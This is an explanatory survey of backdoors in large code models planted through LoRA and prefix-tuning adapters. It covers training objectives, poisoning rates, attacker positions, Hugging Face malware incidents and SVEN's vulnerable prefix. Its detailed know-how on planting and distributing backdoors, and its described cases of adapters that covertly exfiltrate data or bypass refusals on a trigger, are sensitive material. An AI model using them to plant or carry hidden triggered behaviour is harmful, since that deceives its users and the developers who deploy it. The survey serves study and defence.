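# Backdoors planted in large code models through parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and their limits

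## Code models, parameter-efficient fine-tuning and backdoors

A code model is a large language model trained to complete, generate or describe program code. Like other neural networks, it can carry a backdoor, which is trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a code model with a backdoor might write sound code in most files but vulnerable code in files that contain a particular comment. Research on backdoors in code models began in 2020, with models small enough to train in full. Today's code models are far larger, and developers commonly adapt them by parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of parameters that can also hold a backdoor.

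### What a code model computes

A code model's simplest task is completion. Suppose a programmer has typed `files_in_home = os.`, where `os` is Python's module for operating-system functions. The software splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A good model puts much of the probability on `listdir`, the function that lists the contents of a directory. The editor shows the programmer the few most likely tokens. To generate more than one token, the software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

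In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained all the weights of a model based on GPT-2, an early transformer, on public Python repositories and tested it on completions of this kind. The developer's actual choice was among the model's top five suggestions 92.7 percent of the time and came first 68.1 percent. The model's suggestions reflect what programmers in the training repositories tended to write, whether or not it was safe.

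*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, describes a code model as a chain of layers, $f_\theta = f_{n-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_0$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Most current code models are transformers, in which every token enters the chain as a vector called its embedding, and each layer revises the vectors in two steps.

The first step is attention, in which the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It then compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, gives more weight to those that match better, and adds the weighted sum of their values to the token's vector. The position after `os.` can therefore receive information from the variable name `files_in_home` at the start of the line. The second step is a feed-forward block, a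 small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

### Why developers train adapters

A developer who wants to adapt a general model to a particular language or company codebase usually continues training a pre-trained model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. This takes little compute for a model of GPT-2's size (somewhat over 100 million weights). Schuster and colleagues trained theirs in about 12 hours on a single consumer graphics card. A model with seven billion weights needs far more memory. Stored at two bytes per weight, it occupies 14 gigabytes. Training it with Adam, a standard optimiser, also requires a gradient and two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to 56 gigabytes at the same precision,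 before the memory for intermediate results. The developer must also store another 14-gigabyte copy of the model for each new task.

PEFT needs much less memory and storage than full fine-tuning. Training stores gradients and the optimizer's running averages only for the added parameters, and the developer saves those parameters in a separate file, the adapter, which attaches to the pre-trained base model. Training still has to run computations through the whole base model, so PEFT reduces computation less than it reduces memory and storage.

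The three PEFT methods most relevant here are prefix tuning, prompt tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Prefix tuning trains vectors that every attention layer processes as if they came before the input. Prompt tuning adds trained vectors only before the input embeddings, so they affect later layers indirectly. LoRA adds the product of two small trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix, such as one that produces the queries or values.

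LoRA adapters are small files, so they are easy to share. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters uploaded by users, and people often deploy them after little more than a quick check. The person who attaches an adapter may know nothing about the data used to train it.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

The trigger of a backdoor can be something the attacker adds to an input, such as a comment or a statement that never runs. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* that it can also be something already in the input. The attacker then only has to teach the model a new response to it. The payload is the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. This is often code with a known vulnerability, but a model that summarises code could instead give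 a reassuring description of a dangerous function, and a reviewer might then approve the function.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, describe a backdoor using two functions. The function $t$ turns an ordinary input $x$ into a triggered input $t(x)$, and $r$ turns the correct output $y$ into the attacker's output $r(y)$. The target is static if $r$ gives the same result for every $y$, and dynamic if $r$ alters the correct output, for example by putting a false assurance before an otherwise accurate description.

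Attackers commonly install a backdoor by altering training examples, and the poisoning rate is the share of examples they alter. This rate can mislead because the same rate means more altered examples in a larger dataset. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to summarise code. They apparently updated all the models' weights, since the set-up they describe includes no adapter. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, a dataset of 10,000 examples contained one altered example, and the backdoor never worked. At the same rate, a dataset of 200,000 contained twenty, and the backdoor worked in two of the three models with every type of trigger they tried. Twenty altered examples had far less effect in the full dataset of 454,451. Wang and colleagues count that backdoor as successfully implanted, but the most effective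 combination of trigger and model produced the payload on 14.1 percent of triggered inputs, and the other five did so on less than 3 percent.

### What separates a backdoor from ordinary insecurity

A vulnerable code suggestion is weak evidence of a backdoor, because clean models make them too. Before any attack, the GPT-2 model of Schuster and colleagues assigned a 3.8 percent probability to an outdated, insecure encryption mode at one point in an open-source music downloader. Programmers still use that mode, so it appeared in the training data. A targeted attack, which again trained all the weights, raised the probability to 100 percent in the downloader's code. In four files from other projects, the average probability fell from 5.6 percent to roughly zero, because the text that identified the downloader had become part of the trigger.

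Schuster and colleagues' untargeted attack made the insecure mode the top suggestion wherever a programmer had to choose an encryption mode, in any repository. They also call that coding context a trigger, which it is in a loose sense, but anyone who tests the model on encryption code will notice that it is bad at this common task. A model that writes insecure code on every input is even easier to catch. A backdoor is dangerous because the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present, so it passes ordinary tests, which do not contain the trigger.

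Training therefore has to teach the contrast, and the objective has two terms. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, give it in a general form, which for PEFT amounts to

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta,\phi),\,y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x^{*},y_b)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x^{*};\theta,\phi),\,y_b)\big].$$

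Here $x$ is a clean input and $y$ is its correct output, while $x^{*}$ is a triggered input and $y_b$ is the payload. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output is from the target output. For code generation, it is usually the negative log-probability the model assigns to the target. Training adjusts only the adapter's parameters $\phi$ and keeps the base model's weights $\theta$ fixed. Full fine-tuning has no $\phi$ and adjusts $\theta$ instead.

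An attacker who slips altered examples into someone else's dataset does not get to choose the balance between the two terms. Ordinary training averages the loss over all the examples, so at a poisoning rate $\rho$ the objective becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,L_{\text{triggered}}.$$

At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, triggered examples supply a hundredth of the weight in the training loss, which can be enough to plant a backdoor. If the trigger is rare in clean code, few clean examples contradict the association between the trigger and the attacker's target output, so the model can reduce its loss on triggered examples with little increase in its loss on clean ones.

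The clean term keeps the model useful and also confines the payload. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a LoRA backdoor for coding requests in which the training data included normal answers to coding requests without the trigger and to triggered prompts that did not ask for code. The adapter therefore had to learn to produce the payload only for coding requests that contained the trigger. In their targeted attack on code completion, Schuster and colleagues likewise paired insecure examples that contained the targeted project's identifying text with secure examples that lacked it.

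### How to measure a backdoor

Wang and colleagues define the two main measures with one formula. For a set of test inputs $D$,

$$\mathrm{Rate}(D) = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } D \text{ that produce the payload}}{\text{number of inputs in } D}.$$

The result is the attack success rate (ASR) when every input in $D$ contains the trigger, and the false trigger rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, when none does. Clean performance is how well the model does its intended task on inputs without the trigger. The metric depends on the task. Schuster and colleagues used the accuracy of the top five suggestions, while Wang and colleagues used BLEU, which scores the overlap between a generated summary and a human-written one.

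A high ASR means little by itself. Take an invented test with 100 triggered prompts and 1,000 untriggered ones:

| | Payload on triggered prompts | Payload on untriggered prompts | ASR | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 | 5 of 1,000 | 90% | 0.5% |
| Model B | 90 of 100 | 880 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% |

Model A has a backdoor. Model B writes vulnerable code almost regardless of the prompt, and the trigger raises the rate by two percentage points. Both models would have the same attack success rate (ASR), so that metric alone can't distinguish them.

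Even model A's low false trigger rate matters in use. If 10 of 10,000 requests contain the trigger, they yield about 9 payloads, and the remaining 9,990 yield about 50. Most of the vulnerable code that a reviewer could catch would then come from requests without the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to hide and harm users who never used the trigger.

False trigger rates this low do occur. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports on 75 backdoored models, trained with LoRA or a sparse variant of it to respond to general instructions with a fixed hostile sentence when the trigger was present. When each model was given 1,000 prompts without the trigger, 59 never produced the sentence, and none produced it more than five times. The false triggers clustered on a few prompts, one of which asked the model to tidy up some code.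 By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a model with no false triggers in 1,000 prompts could still have a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

A fixed sentence is also an easy payload to count, since a clean model would hardly ever produce it by chance. Vulnerable code is harder because a clean model also writes some. It is therefore useful to compare the rates of vulnerable code for triggered prompts, untriggered prompts, and the same untriggered prompts given to a model without the backdoor. *Poison with Style* (2026), a study of code models fine-tuned with LoRA, gives the percentage of vulnerable code for both triggered and untriggered prompts, so readers can at least see how much the trigger adds.

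### From poisoned completion to poisoned adapters

Histories of the field often start with Schuster and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi released their preprint in June 2020, a month before Schuster and colleagues released theirs. The two papers established different things. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) credits Schuster and colleagues with showing that an attacker can poison code completion through contributed files, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi with the formal pair of trigger and target and the use of dead code as a trigger.

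Schuster and colleagues attacked two code-completion systems, GPT-2 and an older recurrent network called Pythia. They compared an attacker who could only add files to the training data with one who could train the finished model further. Further training raised the models' confidence in the insecure option from 0–20 percent to 30–100 percent in almost all cases. Clean performance barely changed. In three case studies with GPT-2, targeted attacks lowered top-five accuracy from 92.6 percent to between 91.1 and 91.6 percent.

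Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi worked on a smaller task, predicting a method's name from its body, in Java and Python. They trained all the parameters of two kinds of pre-transformer network. Their triggers were dead code, which never runs and so doesn't change the program's behaviour. With 1 percent poisoning and a static target, the payload appeared on 93.6 to 99.9 percent of triggered inputs. Dynamic targets were much harder to teach, and the rate stayed below 70 percent even at 10 percent poisoning. For static targets, the F1 score on clean inputs, which combines precision and recall, stayed within about one point of the baseline. Every false payload is a wrong name, so a stable F1 rules out a large false trigger rate, but a rate of half a percent could easily go unnoticed.

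Later work introduced more kinds of triggers and made them harder to notice, while the models grew larger. In a 2024 survey of attacks on language models, Zhao and colleagues observed that full fine-tuning had become a serious obstacle for attackers as well as developers, and that attacks through PEFT were becoming more common because they needed much less computation. Much of the early evidence for such attacks concerns ordinary text rather than code. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists backdoors planted through LoRA, QLoRA (a version of LoRA that stores the base model at lower precision) and prefix tuning. The prefix-tuning experiments, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also summarises, used T5-small and GPT-2, both small by current standards, to summarise and continue prose.

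Some research on code models in this area studies parameter-efficient fine-tuning as a defense. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) compared LoRA, prefix tuning, prompt tuning and several other methods by how much they reduced vulnerable output from code models, including poisoned ones. In May 2026, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* still described LoRA adapters as a little-studied route for backdoors, and its own experiment poisoned a text classifier rather than a code model.

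## What an attacker with limited access can change

An attacker can try to plant a backdoor in a code model by supplying some of someone else's training data, training and publishing an adapter, submitting data to a company that fine-tunes its own model for customers, or publishing an altered copy of a base model. None of these methods gives the attacker control of the whole system, and all of them depend on other people's actions to cause harm.

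| Attacker's position | What the attacker controls | What stays out of reach | Who must act before harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying training data | Some of the examples | The other examples, the training process and the finished weights | A developer must collect the data, train on it and put the model to use |
| Publishing an adapter | The adapter's data, training and final weights | The user's copy of the base model and the software around it | A user must download the adapter and attach it to the matching base model |
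| Using a hosted fine-tuning service | The submitted dataset and any settings the service offers | The model's weights and the training program | The provider must accept the data and train on it, and someone must then use the tuned model |
| Publishing an altered base model | Every weight in the published copy | Any training the user does later | A user must choose that copy over the original |

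The trigger also has to reach the model. The attacker may be able to supply it, for example in a file that a coding assistant will read. Alternatively, the attacker may rely on text already in the victim's files, as Schuster and colleagues' targeted attacks do.

An attacker usually supplies data by posting altered code on a platform such as GitHub and waiting for a developer to collect it. Chen and colleagues also describe an attack on code-generation systems that collect user feedback, in which the attacker submits malicious snippets as feedback and refines them over time. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. They add that researchers know less about how practical this would be than about tampering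 with the public web.

A customer who plants a backdoor through a hosted service may not need to target other users. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The customer could use the trigger to get those answers, while the provider would see ordinary refusals in any test that lacked the trigger.

A backdoor in a base model sometimes works only after the victim customises the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image classifiers that stays inactive until the user adapts the model by prompt learning, a lightweight form of customisation. In one test before adaptation, images containing the trigger produced the attacker's intended output 0.10 percent of the time, the same rate as in a clean model.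 After adaptation, the rate was close to 99 percent. The attacker had to guess the user's task in advance. In one case where the guess was far off, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model performed so badly on the user's task that the user would have noticed. A more conventional backdoor works as soon as someone runs the base model, although the user's own training may later weaken it.

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

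Chen and colleagues divide backdoor attacks into data poisoning, where the attacker controls only the training data, and model poisoning, where the attacker can manipulate the training process itself. Their review, which covers work up to August 2024, includes 16 papers on backdoor attacks. Thirteen study data poisoning and four study model poisoning, with Schuster and colleagues in both groups. One of the four, PELICAN, finds triggers that no attacker planted and that already work in normally trained models, so an attacker controls the training in the other three.

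Supplying data to another developer is data poisoning, while publishing an adapter or a base model is model poisoning. A hosted fine-tuning service falls between the two because the customer may supply the entire dataset but doesn't run the training. The distinction depends on what the attacker controls, so both kinds of attack can use the same technique. For example, the adapter in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* learned its backdoor from altered training data, but the attack would count as model poisoning in Chen and colleagues' sense if the adapter's publisher had also run the training.

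An attacker who controls training can choose how much weight the triggered examples receive and can test the result. BadCS, an attack on code-search models in Chen and colleagues' review, gives poisoned examples extra weight during training, and its ASR exceeded 90 percent on Python and 80 percent on Java. The review mentions no adapter, so the training apparently updated the whole model. An attacker who trains an adapter can measure its ASR and false trigger rate, retrain it if they are poor, and publish only the best version, whereas someone who adds files to a public repository may never learn whether the backdoor worked.

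### Why publishing an adapter is cheap

PEFT makes this kind of control practical on modest hardware, because it saves an attacker the same memory and storage that it saves a developer. In *The Mole in the Model*, Red Hat (2026), a company that sells software for running and securing AI models, reproduced a LoRA backdoor from Kaplan (2026). The base model had half a billion weights and took up about one gigabyte. The adapter was 35 megabytes and took about six minutes to train on one consumer graphics card.

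The adapter made a general assistant, not a code model, secretly forward confidential pharmaceutical data. In the examples Red Hat reports, the model did this on both triggered prompts and on neither of the two ordinary ones. These four prompts show that the attack can work, but they are far too few to estimate an attack success rate or a false trigger rate. The base model was also very small, so the six-minute figure can't be applied to a code model with billions of weights.

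Distributing the backdoor also takes little effort. It is in a separate adapter file, so the victim can keep using a genuine base model, and checking that model's files against the original publisher's will reveal no changes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* lists code generation among the tasks for which people share adapters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these adapters circulate without institutional review and that a hidden backdoor is hard to find by inspecting LoRA weights directly.

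*LoRATK* reports that an attacker can train one backdoor adapter and merge it, without further training, with many adapters for useful tasks. The merged adapters keep both the backdoor and the useful ability, which gives people a reason to download them. This finding concerns the sharing of LoRA adapters in general, not code models in particular.

An attacker normally has to rely on someone else to download a backdoored adapter, but a badly configured server can weaken that protection. Red Hat describes a setting in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, that lets anyone who can reach the server's interface attach an adapter while the server is running. The setting is off by default, and vLLM's source code includes a warning that it is only for local development. Even with the setting on, requests in Red Hat's demonstration had to name the backdoored adapter, so an attacker who loaded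 one would still have to direct other people's requests to it. Operators can avoid the problem by loading only approved adapters when the server starts.

### What "limited access" means

Descriptions of PEFT backdoors as attacks with limited access can suggest that the attacker needs to know little about the model. Training a prefix or a LoRA adapter normally requires the base model's weights, even though it leaves them unchanged. The attacker has to calculate how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes with the adapter's parameters. If $h_{i+1}$ is the output of layer $i$ and $\phi_i$ are the adapter parameters in that layer, the chain rule gives

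$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_n}\,\frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_{n-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{i+2}}{\partial h_{i+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{i+1}}{\partial \phi_i}.$$

The factors in the middle describe how each later layer responds to the one before it, and they depend on the frozen weights. The training program therefore needs the whole base model in memory and must pass gradients back through it. If the model's weights are public, anyone can meet this requirement by downloading them. The attacker lacks the computing power to retrain the whole model, or the ability to change any part of the victim's system except the adapter.

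The standard labels for access don't make clear what an attacker can change. "White-box" usually means that the attacker can see inside the model, and "black-box" that the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* classifies most backdoor attacks as white-box because they require access to training or fine-tuning data, but its table lists several data-poisoning attacks, including Schuster and colleagues', as "gray-box".

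*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker who takes someone else's public adapter, alters its weights and republishes it. This attacker can read and change all of the adapter's weights but doesn't have the dataset it was trained on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that tests on six public adapters still produced a high attack success rate and fewer false triggers. This is evidence that an attacker doesn't need the original data, but it doesn't show that an attacker can succeed without access to the weights.

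Attackers who only supply training data, whether to another developer or to a hosted service, can plant a backdoor without access to the weights, because someone else computes the gradients. Their main constraint is how much altered data this takes.

### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Souly and colleagues tested whether larger models need more poisoned data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on ordinary text, giving larger models proportionally more of it. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-weight model's training text.

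Earlier work commonly assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make large models harder to attack. If the attacker instead needs only a few poisoned documents, and that number stays nearly constant, a larger dataset offers more places to insert them.

Souly and colleagues compared model sizes only in pretraining. In their fine-tuning experiments, they varied the amount of clean data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the ASR, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, where they could submit data but not see the weights, which is direct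 evidence that a customer of a hosted service can plant a backdoor.

All of these experiments used ordinary text, and the description of the Llama set-up does not specify whether the training was full or parameter-efficient. The figure of 250 comes from pretraining and is not a threshold for fine-tuning. For every poisoned example, the fine-tuning datasets also contained a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. An attacker who could add only triggered examples would have to rely on the victim's data for those untriggered refusals.

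The number of poisoned examples needed may be nearly constant because a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned data. Souly and colleagues suggested this after they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model to plant a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total, apparently because the same number of examples was then spread over fewer steps.

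In Wang and colleagues' experiments on code summarisation, which apparently used full fine-tuning, more clean data did make the attack harder. The same twenty altered examples had far less effect in the full dataset than in one less than half its size. Twenty may have been close to the minimum the attack needed, where a little dilution matters a great deal. The Wang and Souly papers also use different models, tasks and payloads, and neither establishes how many examples an attacker would need when a code model is trained with LoRA or prefix tuning. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more examples, and writing plausible code with a specific vulnerability is more complex than producing gibberish.

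The minimum amount of poisoned data that a backdoor requires hardly constrains someone who publishes an adapter, since they choose the whole dataset and can poison as much of it as needed.

### Incidents, demonstrations and malicious files

There appears to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a real attacker publishing an adapter with a trained backdoor. Attackers did upload malicious models to Hugging Face, the main public hub, but in the documented cases the harm came from programs, scripts or templates packaged with the model.

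- In May 2026, a repository that impersonated an OpenAI release told users to run a script, which installed software that stole their data. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), it showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the figure.
- In October, Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported on fake models that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network at all.
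- In November, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported five malicious models among 3.27 million public repositories. They had 2,428 downloads, which is an upper limit on the number of people affected, since one person can download a file several times.

Some of the models Düzgün found behave much like backdoored models. Each comes with a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation as input for the model. In one campaign aimed at coding agents, a trigger phrase in the user's message caused the template to insert hidden instructions. Nobody had trained the model to connect the phrase with those instructions, and replacing the template would remove the attack. Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in such templates in July 2025.

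Flaws in the software that loads models are a separate problem from trained backdoors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three that allowed a specially made repository to run code on a user's machine during loading. An update to Diffusers fixed them, but it would not stop a trained backdoor, which runs no hidden program when the model loads. Safetensors, a common format for storing weights and sharing LoRA adapters, rejects files with extra data after the weights, but a backdoored adapter can be a valid file.

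Demonstrations of backdoored models are sometimes described as real attacks. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites PoisonGPT as an example of backdoored models already occurring in the wild, but PoisonGPT was a demonstration in which a model altered to give false information was uploaded to a public hub. Kaplan's adapter was also a demonstration, and in Red Hat's reproduction of it, the tool that "sent" the stolen data only wrote invented records to a local file.

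The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Düzgün's detection tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model, and it leaves the weights unchanged when it rebuilds a file, so a backdoor trained into the weights would pass inspection and remain in the cleaned copy. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

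## How a learned prefix steers a frozen code model

Someone who publishes a backdoored adapter has to change what the base model writes without changing its weights. Prefix tuning does this by giving each attention layer some extra vectors to process and leaving the rest of the computation as it was. A prefix can make a code model write vulnerable code much more often than usual. Getting the model to do so only when a trigger is present is harder, and the evidence that a prefix can learn such a condition comes from small models and ordinary text.

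### What attention does with a prefix

In each attention layer, every token has a query, a key and a value. Prefix tuning adds $N$ positions without text in front of the input, and each one supplies a trained key and value to every layer. The input's tokens can receive information from the prefix, but the prefix receives none from them, so its keys and values are the same for every prompt.

A layer runs several copies of attention, called heads, side by side. Take one head, and let $q_t$ be the query at position $t$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ the keys and values of the tokens up to that point, and $d_h$ the length of each vector. Without a prefix, the head's output is a weighted average of the values:

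$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad a_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}.$$

The prefix adds $N$ more terms to both sums. Grouping them together gives

$$o'_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,o_t+\lambda_t\,p_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{P_t}{P_t+T_t}.$$

Here $p_t$ is a weighted average of the prefix's trained values, $P_t$ is the sum of the exponential terms for the prefix's keys, and $T_t$ is the same sum for the keys of the text. The prefix therefore mixes $p_t$ into the head's output, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of $p_t$ in the mixture.

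That share depends on the query, so the same prefix can affect some tokens far more than others. Suppose $T_t=9$ at two positions. If the query at the first matches the prefix's keys poorly and $P_t=1$, the prefix supplies 10 percent of the output there. If the query at the second matches them well and $P_t=9$, the prefix supplies 50 percent. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the altered vectors and mixes in its own part of the prefix, so small changes can build up through the network.

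Gradient descent changes only the prefix's keys and values. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $o'_t$, and $a^{p}_{ti}$ for the weight that position $t$ gives to prefix position $i$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial v^{p}_i}=\sum_t a^{p}_{ti}\,g_t,\qquad
\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial k^{p}_i}=\sum_t a^{p}_{ti}\,\big[g_t\cdot(v^{p}_i-o'_t)\big]\frac{q_t}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

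The first formula moves each trained value in the direction that would lower the loss at the positions that attend to it. The second moves a trained key towards the queries of positions where more of its value would lower the loss, and away from the queries of positions where it would raise the loss. Training can therefore adjust both what the prefix contributes and at which positions it contributes most.

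### The size of a prefix

If the base model has $L$ layers and its keys and values have $d$ numbers each, counting all heads together, one prefix position needs $2Ld$ numbers. A prefix with $N$ positions has

$$|\phi|=2NLd$$

parameters. CodeGen 2.7B, an open code model with 2.7 billion weights, has 32 layers and $d=2{,}560$. Each prefix position therefore takes $2\times32\times2{,}560=163{,}840$ parameters. A budget of 0.1 percent of the model's size, or 2.7 million parameters, pays for about 16 positions. At two bytes per parameter, 16 positions fill about 5 megabytes, while the base model fills 5.4 gigabytes.

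### SVEN: one prefix for secure code and one for vulnerable code

In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) used prefixes of about this size to control how often a code model writes secure code. Their method, SVEN, trains two prefixes for the same frozen model, one favouring secure code and the other vulnerable code. The user attaches one and can discard the other. He and Vechev intended the secure prefix for everyday use and the vulnerable one for testing how far an adversary could degrade a model.

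He and Vechev trained the prefixes on security fixes from GitHub. Each fix supplies a pair of programs, the function before and after the repair. Existing collections of such fixes contained many errors. In one, an automatic keyword search had labelled a commit as the repair of a file-access flaw when it only changed a directory name. They therefore inspected the commits by hand and kept 803 pairs, or 1,606 programs, in Python and C/C++. The programs cover nine kinds of weakness, all from a standard list of the 25 most dangerous. They used a tenth of the programs for validation.

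Most of the code in a pair is identical, and only the edited part determines whether the program is secure. SVEN therefore marks each token with $m_t=1$ if it belongs to the edited part and $m_t=0$ otherwise, and applies different losses to the two regions. Let $c$ be the label of the program (secure or vulnerable), $\neg c$ the opposite label, and $P_c$ the probabilities that the model produces with the prefix for $c$ attached. On the edited code, training minimises

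$$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}=-\sum_t m_t\log P_c(x_t),\qquad
\mathcal L_{\text{CT}}=-\sum_t m_t\log\frac{P_c(x_t)}{P_c(x_t)+P_{\neg c}(x_t)}.$$

Consider a fix that adds a call to a function that makes user input safe to display. The language-modelling loss $\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$ raises the probability of that call under the secure prefix. The contrastive loss $\mathcal L_{\text{CT}}$ also makes the call more likely under the secure prefix than under the vulnerable one. On the unchanged code, a third loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour:

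$$\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}=\sum_t(1-m_t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_c\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the prefix moves the next-token probabilities from those of the base model. The full objective is a weighted sum of the three losses. When He and Vechev put too much weight on the contrastive loss, the model's code worked less often, and when they put too much on the KL loss, the prefixes had less control over security. Treating all the code in a program alike gave weaker results than separating the two regions. Training on a dataset about 19 times larger that had not been manually inspected also gave weaker results.

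To test security, He and Vechev gave each model 18 unfinished programs that it could complete safely or unsafely. They sampled 25 completions for each, removed duplicates and any that would not compile or parse, and checked the rest with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known flaws. They repeated this ten times. To test whether the code worked, they used HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with unit tests. In the table, pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, and pass@100 is the share it solves at least once in 100 attempts.

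| CodeGen 2.7B | Secure share of valid programs | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 59.1% | 14.0% | 41.6% |
| Secure prefix | 92.3% | 11.7% | 41.0% |
| Vulnerable prefix | 36.8% | 12.5% | 39.8% |

He and Vechev describe the loss of working code as slight. That is fair for pass@100, but the model lost about a tenth of its single-attempt successes with the vulnerable prefix and about a sixth with the secure prefix. A user would probably not notice either loss in daily work. The security figures are shares of distinct valid programs, so they differ somewhat from the chance that any one suggestion is secure.

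The averages combine very different results for the nine weaknesses. The vulnerable prefix produced low security rates for five of them, including SQL injection (where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command) and file paths that lead outside a permitted directory. It slightly affected reads beyond the end of an array. For the remaining three (integer overflow, writing outside a buffer and using memory after releasing it), the model's code was about as secure as it was without a prefix.

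Prefixes for CodeGen models of 350 million and 6.1 billion weights gave similar results. The vulnerable prefix lowered the share of generated code that was secure by 23.5 and 25.3 percentage points, respectively, and the secure prefix raised it from about 60 percent to more than 85 percent. Even for the largest model, training took less than three hours and less than 80 gigabytes of GPU memory.

SVEN also worked on InCoder, with 6.7 billion weights, and SantaCoder, with 1.3 billion. The tests on these models covered only six of the nine weaknesses because SantaCoder often wrote C and C++ code that would not compile. The secure prefix made both models more secure, and the vulnerable prefix made them less secure. With the vulnerable prefix, SantaCoder's pass@1 was about the same as without a prefix (14.1 percent against 13.8), but its pass@100 fell from 38.5 to 34.2 percent.

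The prefixes had less influence on weaknesses missing from the training data. On four of these, CodeGen 2.7B wrote secure code 53.4 percent of the time without a prefix, 77.1 percent with the secure prefix and 44.7 percent with the vulnerable one. On thirteen others, the figures were 49.1, 57.3 and 44.8 percent. The vulnerable prefix seems to encode particular insecure coding patterns more than a general tendency to write insecure code.

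### Why the vulnerable prefix is not yet a backdoor

SVEN's vulnerable prefix acts on every input. To test how well the prefixes withstood changes in wording, He and Vechev made 16 variants of one database task, with changes such as misspellings, rewritten comments and different surrounding code. With the vulnerable prefix attached, at most 1.6 percent of the programs were secure in any variant, even when a comment asked the model to do the task securely. They list the prefix's independence from the user's prompt among SVEN's limitations and suggest that linking the two might make it more accurate.

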